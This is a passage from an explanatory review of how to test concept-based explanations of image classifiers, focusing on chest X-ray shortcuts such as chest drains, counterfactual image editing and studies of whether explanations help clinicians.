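When two rules fit equally well, only images with one property and not the other can separate them. Researchers have looked for such images in the case of chest drains. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a DenseNet-121 trained on ChestX-ray14, a large American collection, and found an AUROC for pneumothorax of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) also reports worse results without the drain images, both on ChestX-ray14 and on CheXpert, another American collection.

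This doesn't quite prove that the classifiers respond to drains. Doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, which is also easier to see, so part of the gap could be due to size. X-rays with a drain and no pneumothorax, like x3 in the invented example, are better evidence. If a classifier flags these far more often than X-rays with neither, the size of the pneumothorax can't be the reason.

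The mix of images also affects how well a false rule scores. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses training sets built so that 75% of the X-rays with a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25% of those without. In a set of 100 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 100 without, in these proportions, the rule "drain" matches 100 X-rays. A classifier that detects pneumothorax perfectly and ignores drains flags 75 of them, so the rule's precision and recall are both 75%. Someone who saw only this rule might well conclude that the classifier was faulty. If each of the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain had 50 X-rays instead, the rule's precision would fall to 50%, which is the share of all the X-rays that the classifier flags.

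### Rules that fit by chance

With a large vocabulary, the search can find a rule that fits almost any set of decisions. To measure how easily this happens, a researcher can shuffle the classifier's decisions among the images, keep each image's description the same, and run the search again. Repeating this many times shows what scores the search reaches when the decisions are unrelated to the descriptions.

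In the invented example, there are 20 ways to flag three of the six X-rays, and only two of them have a perfect rule. "Drain" matches x1, x2 and x3, and "pneumothorax" matches x1, x2 and x4. A random shuffle of the flags therefore has a one in ten chance of producing a perfect rule, so the perfect score of "drain" is weak evidence on its own.

For the 273 desert photographs, the calculation is less clear-cut. The most precise rule for "desert road" had five conditions and matched 16 photographs, all of which the classifier had put in that class. If someone had chosen the rule in advance, the probability of this happening by chance would be

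$$\frac{\binom{139}{16}}{\binom{273}{16}} \approx \frac{1}{77{,}000}$$

But nobody chose the combination in advance. The 1,155 concepts form about 17 trillion combinations of five. Most match no photograph and many match the same ones, so the true number of chances is far smaller, but it could easily exceed 77,000. Shuffling would settle the question, because the shuffled search can select from just as many combinations.

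A second check is to find the rules on one part of the explanation dataset and score them on the held-out images. Liartis and colleagues did this for the mushroom table, but they scored the rules for the desert photographs on the same images used to find them. When two properties usually occur together, neither check can show which one the classifier uses. If nearly every patient with a drain in a hospital has a pneumothorax, a false rule about drains will score well on held-out images from that hospital and easily beat the shuffled results.

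### Concepts missing from the vocabulary

If the vocabulary for the six X-rays had no terms for devices, x1 and x4 would have the same description, "pneumothorax", although the classifier flagged only x1. X-rays x3 and x5 would both be "effusion", although it flagged only x3. Identical descriptions with different decisions are a sign that something is missing. They also limit how well any explanation in that vocabulary can do. If $n(d,c)$ is the number of exemplars with description $d$ and decision $c$, the largest share of the $n$ decisions that any rule or set of rules can reproduce is

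$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_d \max_c\, n(d,c)$$

If the descriptions leave out devices, the limit is 4 out of 6, so at least a third of the decisions remain unexplained. If they include devices, it rises to 6 out of 6, partly because every description is then unique. Detailed scene graphs are nearly always unique, so the limit is useless for them. Another test is to train a simple model to predict the classifier's decisions from the descriptions and test it on held-out images. The share of decisions it gets wrong is an estimate of how much the vocabulary leaves out. This estimate is too high because some of the mistakes come from errors in the descriptions, such as a drain that the radiologist didn't mention.

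Some missing concepts would never occur to a radiologist. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* describes experiments by Boland and colleagues in which the planted shortcut was faint noise spread evenly over the image. No list of findings or devices includes such noise. A red square, which the paper gives as an example of a localised shortcut, would at least be easy to name once someone had seen it.

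When the missing concept is known, a second classifier can label the images for it. CheXpert has no labels for drains, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* trained a network on a labelled subset to detect them. The network's AUROC was 0.84 on only 60 test images, so the paper kept only the X-rays with very high or very low drain scores. This reduces errors but also removes the X-rays in which a drain is hard to see. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a detector, designed by a coding agent, that found every drain in its test set and had an overall accuracy of 97.1%.

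Even that accuracy can be a problem if drains are rare. The detector missed no drains, so all its errors were false alarms. In a collection of 1,000 X-rays of which 50 have a drain, the same rate of false alarms would mislabel at least 28 of the other 950. More than a third of the "drain" labels would then be wrong, so someone should check those X-rays by eye.

Finding an unsuspected concept is harder, and access to the network's internal values helps. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, of which only a few are active at once. For each feature, an AI agent receives the five X-rays that activate the feature most strongly, with the active patches highlighted. The agent then rates the feature from 0 (clear evidence of pneumothorax) to 10 (a spurious cue). Its instructions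 list the cues to watch for, including drains, electrodes, pacemakers, image borders, text burned into the image, and signs that the patient was lying down or that the machine was portable. That list would be a good addition to the vocabulary of any explanation dataset for chest X-rays. Text, for example, can show where an image comes from, and so how ill the patient is likely to be, because hospitals often mark their X-rays with their own letters or labels.

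### Another dataset, another explanation

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares two explanations of the same scene classifier, a ResNet18 trained on Places365. One explanation used 19,733 annotated photographs from ADE20K, and the other used 10,103 from Pascal. If the explanations described only the classifier, they should have agreed.

The explanations often differed depending on whether ADE20K or Pascal was used to produce them. The simplest of the three methods fits a weighted sum of the concepts in each image to the classifier's decisions. For the class "hockey arena", the most important concepts were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard with ADE20K, but a plaything and a road with Pascal. For corn fields, "dog" was prominent with Pascal but not with ADE20K. A method that labels single neurons gave very different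 labels to 60 out of 123. It labeled one neuron a detector of pool tables with ADE20K and of horses with Pascal.

Concept activation vectors also differed between the two datasets. For 32 concepts common enough to compare, the two vectors for the same concept had an average similarity of 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Yet each vector recognised its concept well within its own dataset. The low similarity is not necessarily a problem, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions, many different directions can separate images with a chair from images without one. Testing whether a vector from one dataset recognises the concept in the other would be more informative.

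Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the datasets contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20K images. Small samples may be another reason. They used 60% of each dataset to fit the explanations, an average of about 17 Pascal images for each of the 365 classes. With so few images and a long list of concepts, a plaything and a road could have ended up in the explanation for hockey by chance. Explaining the classifier with two random halves of the same dataset would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

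They also trained simple models to recognise the concepts, and found most concepts harder to learn than the classes. This casts doubt on explanations such as "bathroom, because of the bathtub", which suggest that the network first detects the bathtub. On a scale that corrects for how common each one is, the median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the Places365 classes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts that best explained it ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". For the bird photographs in CUB, the medians were 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

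They argue that an explanation should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. That seems too strict. The network had learned the classes from all of Places365, whereas the concept models were simple linear ones built on the features of an already trained network, so the comparison makes the classes look easier to learn. A network can also use a concept that it detects poorly as one weak clue among many. A low score is still a good reason to doubt an explanation that uses the concept. Drains would pass this test easily, because a small network can detect them accurately.

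Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend an explanation dataset that resembles the classifier's training data. Such a dataset shows how often a rule holds in practice, but separating two properties that usually occur together still requires images with unusual combinations, such as X-rays that show drains but no pneumothorax. Repeating the analysis on a second dataset is useful in either case, as with the finding about pets and veterinarians' offices.

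Even better datasets reveal only associations between concepts and the classifier's decisions. To go further, Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest generating images with and without a concept and checking whether the decision changes.

### Changing the image and classifying it again

Spanos and colleagues built a system of this kind, V-CECE, which turns a semantic counterfactual into an edited photograph:

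1. Find the nearest image in another class by edit distance and list the edits that turn one description into the other, using WordNet for the costs.
2. Choose the next edit. In the "local" version, a multimodal language model looks at the current image and picks the most sensible edit. In the "global" version, the edits with the highest importance over all images come first. A third version takes the edits for this image in the global order.
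3. Find the area to change. One program locates the object and another outlines it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decides where a new object should go, or what is probably behind an object that has to disappear.
4. Repaint that area with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaving the rest of the photograph almost untouched.
5. Give the new image to the classifier. Stop if the decision has changed, and otherwise return to step 2 until no edits are left.

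V-CECE stops as soon as the decision changes, so it can leave out many of the incidental differences in the complete list of edits. For a ResNet18 classifier on random Visual Genome photographs, the earlier methods listed about 12 edits per image, while V-CECE changed the decision after 2.5 edits on average and succeeded for 96 to 98% of the images. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions on images it had classified as bedrooms, the number of edits with any importance fell from 121 to 12.

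The shorter lists are easier to read, and they are tested by editing the image until the classifier's output changes. But the last edit before the change isn't necessarily the cause. The earlier edits may have contributed most of the effect, or the repainting itself may have changed the output. Repainting the same area with the same content would be a simple control for the effect of repainting.

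Spanos and colleagues also compared classifiers with people on BDD100K, a collection of photographs taken from cars, using the classes "stop" and "move". Volunteers marked the point in each sequence of edited images where they thought the answer should change. DenseNet, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet are convolutional networks, the older standard design, and Swin is a vision transformer.

| Classifier | Edits until its decision changed | Edits until people thought it should | Images without visible faults |
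|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 5.22 | 2.21 | 59.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 7.35 | 2.27 | 34.2% |
| EfficientNet | 5.96 | 2.66 | 30.2% |
| Swin | 6.31 | 2.25 | 56.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.91 | 1.88 | 69.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.19 | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.37 | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 4.33 | 2.69 | 70.0% |

(In one place, the paper gives DenseNet's 59.7% as the share of images with faults, but its table lists it as the share without.)

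One photograph showed a car blocking the road. After the first edit removed the car, people agreed that the answer should be "move", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave that answer. DenseNet changed its decision only after six edits, which had also removed a pavement and a building and left a halo in the image. The edits that changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer from "stop" to "move" mostly removed cars, poles, streetlights and people, while those that changed the convolutional networks' answers had no clear pattern. The most important concept scored 0.23 for DenseNet and 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

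Spanos and colleagues conclude that multimodal language models use concepts much as people do, while the smaller networks don't. If so, a rule about cars could fit DenseNet's decisions without explaining them well. But their results on Visual Genome don't show the same gap, as the convolutional ResNet18 needed 2.5 edits there, slightly fewer than the 2.7 to 3.0 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed. DenseNet's behaviour on driving scenes may therefore have more to do with that task, or with the effect of repainted images, than with its design. About 40% of the images had visible faults by the time DenseNet changed its decision. The survey was also small, as the researchers acknowledge, and newer models have replaced all the Claude versions they tested.

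If removing the car leaves the decision unchanged in image after image, and the edited images look right to a person, then an explanation based on cars is false for that classifier, however well it fits the decisions on the original images.

### Generated chest X-rays

Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the black-box smoothly*, trained a generator to alter a chest X-ray until a classifier, a DenseNet-121 trained on MIMIC-CXR, gives it a chosen score. The altered image had to look like a real X-ray and receive the requested score, and reversing the change had to restore the original. Raising the score in ten steps produces a sequence of images in which, for example, the heart gradually grows.

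The altered images moved the classifier's score across almost its whole range in 91% of cases for an enlarged heart, 97% for pleural effusion and 98% for oedema (fluid in the lungs). CycleGAN, an older generator that learns to turn healthy X-rays into diseased ones without using the classifier, did so in only 43 to 57% of cases.

Singla and colleagues identified what had changed using measurements that doctors already rely on. A heart counts as enlarged if it takes up more than half the width of the chest. An effusion blunts the sharp corner between the diaphragm and the chest wall. Both measurements moved in the expected direction when the classifier's score changed, and the differences were far too large to be due to chance. Singla and colleagues conclude that the classifier relied on clinically relevant features.

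The evidence supports only the conclusion that enlarging the heart, together with the generator's other changes, raises the score. The generator learned from real X-rays, and most of those that score highly for an enlarged heart show one. It would therefore probably enlarge the heart even if the classifier were responding to something else that usually accompanies an enlarged heart.

Devices are a particular weak point. Singla and colleagues penalised the generator for removing pacemakers and other hardware, so that doctors wouldn't think they were looking at a different patient. This makes sense for images shown to doctors, but it also makes the generator less likely to reveal that a classifier depends on a device. Even with the penalty, a detector found a pacemaker in only 52% of the altered versions of X-rays that originally had one, up from 40% without it. The detector was 80% accurate,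 so it must have missed some. If a device and a finding disappear from an X-ray together, the new score can't show which of them mattered.

In *CoRPA*, Rafferty and colleagues used generated X-rays to test classifiers' robustness. They started from the list of concepts in each X-ray's report and either replaced some signs of a condition with other signs of the same condition, such as "fluid" with "meniscus sign" (the curved upper edge of an effusion), or added signs of another condition. They edited the report to match by removing sentences or inserting sentences from other reports, then generated an image from the new text with a version of Stable Diffusion trained on chest X-rays. They tested seven classifiers on 14,360 images made from 3,590 X-rays.

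The classifiers failed on 47.3% of the images with changes within a condition and on 88.2% of those with an added condition. Rafferty and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifiers are fragile, but the second figure is hard to interpret because it is close to what guessing would produce. To pass, a classifier had to rank both conditions above the other four, and random guesses would fail to do this 14 times in 15, or 93.3% of the time. The average AUROC was also low on the generated images, at 0.52 to 0.55, compared with 0.65 to 0.85 on real ones.

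One possible reason is that the generated images didn't show the findings in the text, which the paper doesn't report checking. The generator also doesn't start from the original X-ray, so the whole image can change along with the concept. Generating an image from each unedited report would show how much of the failure comes from the generator. Altering one part of a real X-ray is a more informative way to test an explanation. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a model that modifies chest X-rays to find and correct image classifiers' shortcuts.

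### When the generator misleads

A generator's edits are affected by which things appear together in its training images. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example. Diffusion models make an image by gradually removing noise, and earlier methods guided them with a separate classifier that had to work on noisy images. The paper's system, C-VCE, instead has a concept bottleneck inside the generator. The user switches a concept such as "smiling" on or off, and the generator changes only the areas that matter most for that concept. On photographs of celebrities' faces, the edits succeeded 97.9% of the time and changed the pixels about 31% less than an earlier method.

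They then tried adding beards to women's faces, a combination that is very rare in the dataset. The earlier method produced beards that the classifier detected 74.8% of the time, though they looked artificial. C-VCE succeeded 1.3% of the time and otherwise left the face mostly unchanged. When they used C-VCE to make women's faces male, it kept hair length but removed makeup, because the dataset includes men with long hair but presumably few men with makeup.

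This is a serious problem for testing an explanation, though Oueslati and colleagues see it as a strength because the results look natural. Suppose a generator has learned from hospital archives in which most pneumothoraces come with a drain. When used to add a pneumothorax, it may add a drain too, and the classifier's new decision would then seem to be about the disease. When used to remove only the drain, it may do nothing. Such a generator is least able to produce the rare combinations that would show whether the classifier is responding to the disease or the drain.

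Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, avoid generators because, in their view, one black box shouldn't explain another. Their method starts with an image that the classifier has called healthy and finds the most similar image that the classifier has called diseased. A program covers parts of the diseased image in many combinations to find a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the classifier to call it diseased. The method then takes a small area of the healthy image and moves its pixel values, step by step, towards the values in that set. If the classifier still calls the image healthy, the method tries a larger area.

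The test used 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions, but no X-rays. With strict limits on how different the new image could be, the method changed the classifier's decision for 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin photographs. Two methods based on generators could also change most decisions, but only by altering the images much more. The images from one of the generators were also more similar to each other than the originals were. That generator had apparently learned one standard change that worked on every image, which explains little about any particular patient.

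The drawback is that the altered patch may not look like anything a doctor could name. Kelly and colleagues reply that a test of the classifier doesn't need realistic images, and that if a meaningless patch changes "healthy" to "tumour", the test has exposed just the kind of fault it should. This is partly right, but nearly every image classifier has adversarial examples, so finding one doesn't distinguish a good classifier from a bad one. For checking a rule, it is more useful that the user can choose which area to change. If changing only the area around a drain reverses the decision, and similar changes elsewhere in the same X-ray don't, that is strong evidence for a rule about drains.

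In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) leave out the classifier. They compare images of healthy people with images of patients, separate what the two groups share from what is specific to each, and swap only the specific part. Leaving out the classifier keeps its faults from affecting the result, but also means the result can't explain the classifier. It shows how the two datasets differ, and if most of the patients have drains, the drain will count as part of the difference.

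A few precautions make edited images more trustworthy. A person should check for the intended change and for any others, preferably without knowing how the classifier responded. The experiment should include control images that went through the same generator without the intended change. Repeating the experiment with a second generator trained on other data also helps, because the two are less likely to share the same false associations.

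### Shortcuts with a known answer

The explanation methods also need testing on classifiers with known faults. The grey cubes in CLEVR-Hans3 served this purpose for computer-rendered solids. For X-rays, *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment with the view, the position from which staff took the X-ray. The researchers trained effusion classifiers on sets in which the link between view and effusion ranged over ten levels, from 0.50 to 0.95. They then generated a version of each test X-ray with the other view and compared the classifiers' decisions on the original, the altered image and a control.

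As the link grew stronger, the AUROC on the altered images fell towards 0.5, while on the original images it declined more gradually. The usual accuracy figures alone would have led readers to underestimate how much the classifiers relied on the view. The paired images revealed this reliance because the effusion was supposed to stay the same in both. The researchers also tried to reduce the shortcut by training on view-flipped images. They used a different generator for the audit because a classifier might otherwise have passed by having become used to the training generator's images.

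A method for finding faults in classifiers should not find faults that aren't there. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) describes a classifier that performed about equally well with and without chest drains. If a method indicated that this classifier relied on drains, the method or the explanation dataset would probably be at fault. The classifier is an imperfect control, though. Only 39 of the 195 pneumothoraces in the data had no drain, so a moderate difference in performance could have gone unnoticed.

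The training sets with the planted drain shortcut allow a cleaner comparison. A researcher could train one classifier on X-rays in which 75% of the pneumothoraces have a drain and another on X-rays in which drains are equally common with and without a pneumothorax. A colleague who doesn't know which classifier is which would then search for rules and counterfactuals for both, using the same balanced explanation dataset. A trustworthy method should point to drains for the first classifier, if that classifier has learned the shortcut, and not for the second. Splitting the test X-rays by whether they show a drain, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did, would show whether the first classifier has learned it.

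## Testing whether the explanation helps people

An explanation can describe a classifier accurately without helping the reader. Studies with people measure three things: whether readers like an explanation, whether it lets them predict the classifier's decisions, and whether it improves their own decisions. Researchers often measure the first and assume the other two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations for medical images. In 21 of them, the clinicians only gave opinions or checked the explanations by eye, so the results can't show whether the explanations changed their diagnoses.

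### Which explanations people prefer

Dervakos and colleagues used bird photographs from CUB to test their semantic counterfactuals on 33 people. Each person saw a photograph and two counterfactual images of other species, one chosen by the semantic method and the other by a rival method that uses the classifier's internals. They asked participants to ignore posture and background and pick the bird that was semantically closer to the one in the original photograph.

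| Classifier | Chose the semantic method's image | Chose the rival's image | Couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.93% | 14.65% | 50.42% |
| VGG-16 | 23.65% | 13.68% | 62.67% |

Among the answers that expressed a preference, 70% favored the semantic method for ResNet-50 and 63% favored it for VGG-16. This is a good result for a method that needs only the classifier's outputs. But at least half of all answers were "can't tell", because the two methods often found very similar images and sometimes the same one.

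The participants also only compared birds, without having to read a list of edits or answer a question about the classifier. The semantic method looks for the image with the closest description, so asking which bird is semantically closer mostly tests whether the search works. Dervakos and colleagues conclude that users find their explanations understandable and satisfactory, but this study didn't measure either.

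Dimitriou and colleagues ran a similar survey of their whole-graph method with 33 software engineering students. The students preferred its images in 48.86% of cases and those retrieved using sets of concepts in 19.32%. In the comparison with a method that uses the classifier's internals, they preferred the whole-graph method's images in 48.42% of cases and the other method's in 26.27%. The preference is clearer than in the previous survey, but it again concerns the retrieved images.

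For chest X-rays, Rafferty and colleagues had a radiologist score explanations from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, another method that makes heat maps, mostly scored 0, often because they highlighted clear areas of lung or areas outside the lungs. XpertXAI, their bottleneck model, scored far higher. The paper mentions only one radiologist, so the rater may also have chosen XpertXAI's concepts. A bigger problem is that explanations score higher when they resemble a radiologist's own reasoning. If a cancer classifier responded to chest drains, an accurate explanation of it should score 0.

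Trust is just as ambiguous a measure. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians three kinds of explanation for a model that uses hospital records to predict which patients will deteriorate. On a scale from −2 to 2, participants rated how much they agreed that the explanation had increased their trust. The average was 0.54 for scores showing how much each measurement contributed, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. However, all five cases were realistic high-risk patients whom the model had rated as high-risk, so the study can't show whether participants would have trusted a wrong prediction just as much.

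People can also misjudge their own understanding. In one study that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 27 ophthalmologists often thought they understood the explanations better than they did.

### Learning to predict the classifier

Dimitriou and colleagues also tested whether their explanations could teach people to distinguish two classes of bird. None of the students knew anything about bird species. The test had three stages:

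1. The students saw unlabelled photographs and could answer "class A", "class B" or "I don't know".
2. They studied pairs of examples, one from each class, with coloured nodes marking the edits that turn the first description into the second. Seventeen students saw the photographs and the scene graphs, while the other 16 saw only the graphs and edits.
3. They sorted the photographs from the first stage into the two classes, without any graphs and without the option "I don't know".

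The students who had seen photographs were right 93.88% of the time, and those who had seen only graphs were right 89.28% of the time. The second result is more impressive, because those students had to recognise features in a photograph from phrases such as "cone-shaped beak". The first group might have learned as much from labelled photographs alone, and the study had no comparison group to check this. Dimitriou and colleagues also cite a score of 82.1% for the rival method, but it comes from an earlier study of that method with different participants.

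The edits clearly showed the students how the two classes differ, but it is less clear that the students learned anything about the classifier. The edits come from people's descriptions of the birds, and when a classifier is usually right, its decisions nearly match the true species. The students would therefore learn much the same thing from the edits about any accurate classifier.

A better test would use images that the classifier gets wrong. A student who has learned how the classifier works should predict its mistakes, while one who has only learned about birds will name the true species. With the invented X-rays, someone who understands the rule "drain" should predict the mistakes on x3 and x4.

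According to *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), Wang and Yin found that explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its input changed.

### Whether people make better decisions

There may not yet be a study in which radiologists diagnosed patients with the help of rules or counterfactuals from coded X-ray descriptions. The closest evidence comes from concept bottleneck models and from other kinds of medical image.

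The largest experiment, reported in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), used members of the public. In it, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and 342 sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two. Its six concepts for emails included "time pressure" and "reply request", and those for sparrows were visible features such as a striped chest. The table shows how often people were right.

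| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and the concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could edit | 83% | 83% |

Adding concepts to the answer raised accuracy by two to four percentage points, which could be due to chance. About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did. When those people are excluded, accuracy on the sparrows in the last row rises to 86%, which is better than with the answer alone, but the difference is barely significant (p = 0.049). Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose to edit may be more careful, but reply that leaving out the same kind of people made no difference for emails.

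When editing the model's concepts for sparrows, participants changed 33% of those it had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. The conditions were favourable, though, because Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which all six features were visible. CUB's labels describe the species, so a bird photographed from behind can still have the label "striped chest".

The best evidence from doctors comes from dermatology. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each judged whether 16 magnified skin images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. They first received only the AI's diagnosis, and in a second phase they also received an explanation that named the established signs of each condition and marked where they were.

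Average accuracy, with melanomas and moles counting equally, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, or roughly one more correct diagnosis for every 36 images. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Both phases used the same images, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing them a second time. Eye tracking showed that dermatologists looked at more points when they disagreed with the AI, which Chanda and colleagues interpret as a sign of greater mental effort.

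Only six of the studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues used concept-based explanations. In the largest, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations of ultrasound scans in pregnancy useful in about three quarters of cases. In another, seven radiologists scored prostate scans more accurately with concepts they could interact with. Two studies of heat maps for prostate scans, with ten radiologists each, found no such benefit. These groups are too small to be conclusive, but larger studies of heat maps also found no clear benefit. AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heat maps raised it only to 88.5%, a further gain that could be due to chance. In another study, 45 emergency physicians reading chest X-rays for COVID-19 in their routine work did not change their diagnoses after seeing the AI's predictions with Grad-CAM maps.

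There is less evidence about whether explanations save time. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), radiologists wrote reports substantially faster with an AI's written reasoning than by hand. In a survey about speed and confidence, they also rated the full reasoning well above a bare list of findings. But the measured time saving is for AI assistance as a whole, and some of it may come from reusing the AI's text in the report.

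### When the classifier is wrong

An average can hide over-reliance, meaning that people follow advice even when it is wrong. If the classifier is right in a share $p$ of cases, and an explanation changes people's accuracy by $\Delta_{\text{right}}$ on those cases and by $\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$ on the others, the total change is

$$\Delta = p\,\Delta_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$$

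For a classifier that is right 95% of the time, a gain of one percentage point on its correct decisions cancels out a loss of 19 points on its mistakes. Studies should therefore report results for correct decisions and mistakes separately.

Bogani and colleagues found that, on emails the model had misjudged, people were right 55% of the time when they saw only its answer and 68% when they also saw the concepts. On misjudged sparrows, people who could edit the concepts were right 60% of the time. The overall scores imply that people without any help were right about 69% of the time on the same birds. Wrong advice therefore seems to have misled people even when they could inspect and correct the concepts, although this difference was not statistically significant.

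Doctors can also trust wrong AI predictions. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. The physicians rated a box on the image combined with a written report higher than the other explanations, but across all the methods tested, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which ten clinicians followed 86% of the AI's predictions even when these were deliberately wrong. In another study, concept scores shown with typical examples made six clinicians more confident in both right and wrong predictions.

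*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* discusses this problem as the "white box paradox": a persuasive explanation can lead people to trust advice more than they should. More detail can make the problem worse. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) found that high confidence scores increased trust among 28 health professionals working on breast cancer cases, but also led to over-reliance and lower accuracy. Ud Din and colleagues, who appear to be summarizing the same study, add that accuracy was highest with the simplest version of the AI's advice.

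*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that a biased AI with explanations reduced 457 clinicians' accuracy in diagnosing acute respiratory failure by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations didn't reveal the bias, but this figure doesn't show that they caused the drop, since biased predictions can mislead people without any explanation.

Some studies found the opposite. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which experts with heat maps were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. How an explanation is presented may matter. According to Ud Din and colleagues, ten clinicians became more accurate, and trusted the AI more appropriately, when it gave evidence both for and against a diagnosis. In another study, 16 clinicians' accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar cases. Both designs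 make clinicians compare alternatives. A semantic counterfactual could do the same, since it includes a real image that received a different decision.

### What to show to whom

Clinicians want short explanations. In Brown and colleagues' study, 32 of 38 preferred a few important conditions to a full rule, even though the full rules had only two to six conditions. Bogani and colleagues kept to six concepts to limit mental effort, citing Ramaswamy and colleagues on why long lists are impractical, and XpertXAI displays two. These studies don't establish the best number, but one rule with three or four conditions is a reasonable starting point for doctors. Many of the rules and edit lists described earlier would be too long, so the first step is to remove every condition that doesn't affect the scores.

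For the same reason, a doctor doesn't need every exception. A summary such as "The classifier flagged three of the four X-rays with a device" is short and shows that the rule can fail. If the current patient resembles the exception, the doctor should see that X-ray too. A developer should see all the exceptions, with their images, because they may reveal a missing concept or a coding error. None of the studies above tested whether listing exceptions helps, though the benefit of showing evidence against a diagnosis suggests that it might.

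The terms should be general enough to cover similar cases but specific enough for the reader to check on the image. Editing concepts was associated with better decisions about sparrows, whose features people could see, but not about emails, where "time pressure" is a matter of opinion. "Pleural finding" has a similar weakness because it covers both pneumothorax and effusion, so a doctor would need to see the specific finding beside it. In a study by Confalonieri and colleagues, people found decision trees built with an ontology easier to understand than those built without one. This supports using a hierarchy but doesn't settle which level to show. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* recommends that explanations follow the standard frameworks clinicians already use for diagnosis.

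A doctor usually needs to understand a prediction about one patient. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations based on features of the current image than with those based on typical examples. It also cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most and experts gained little. A hospital should therefore test an explanation with the people who will use it, and the test should include cases where the classifier is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends comparing the prediction alone, the prediction with an explanation, and the prediction with both an explanation and a measure of uncertainty.

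Developers need rules for whole classes and counts of edits over many images, because a fault such as reliance on drains is hard to recognise from one case. Classifiers with planted faults can test whether developers find the fault, as well as whether the method reveals it. Until someone fixes a classifier known to rely on drains, doctors need a plain warning that a flag on a patient with a drain is weak evidence of a pneumothorax, and that the absence of a flag on a patient without a drain doesn't rule one out.
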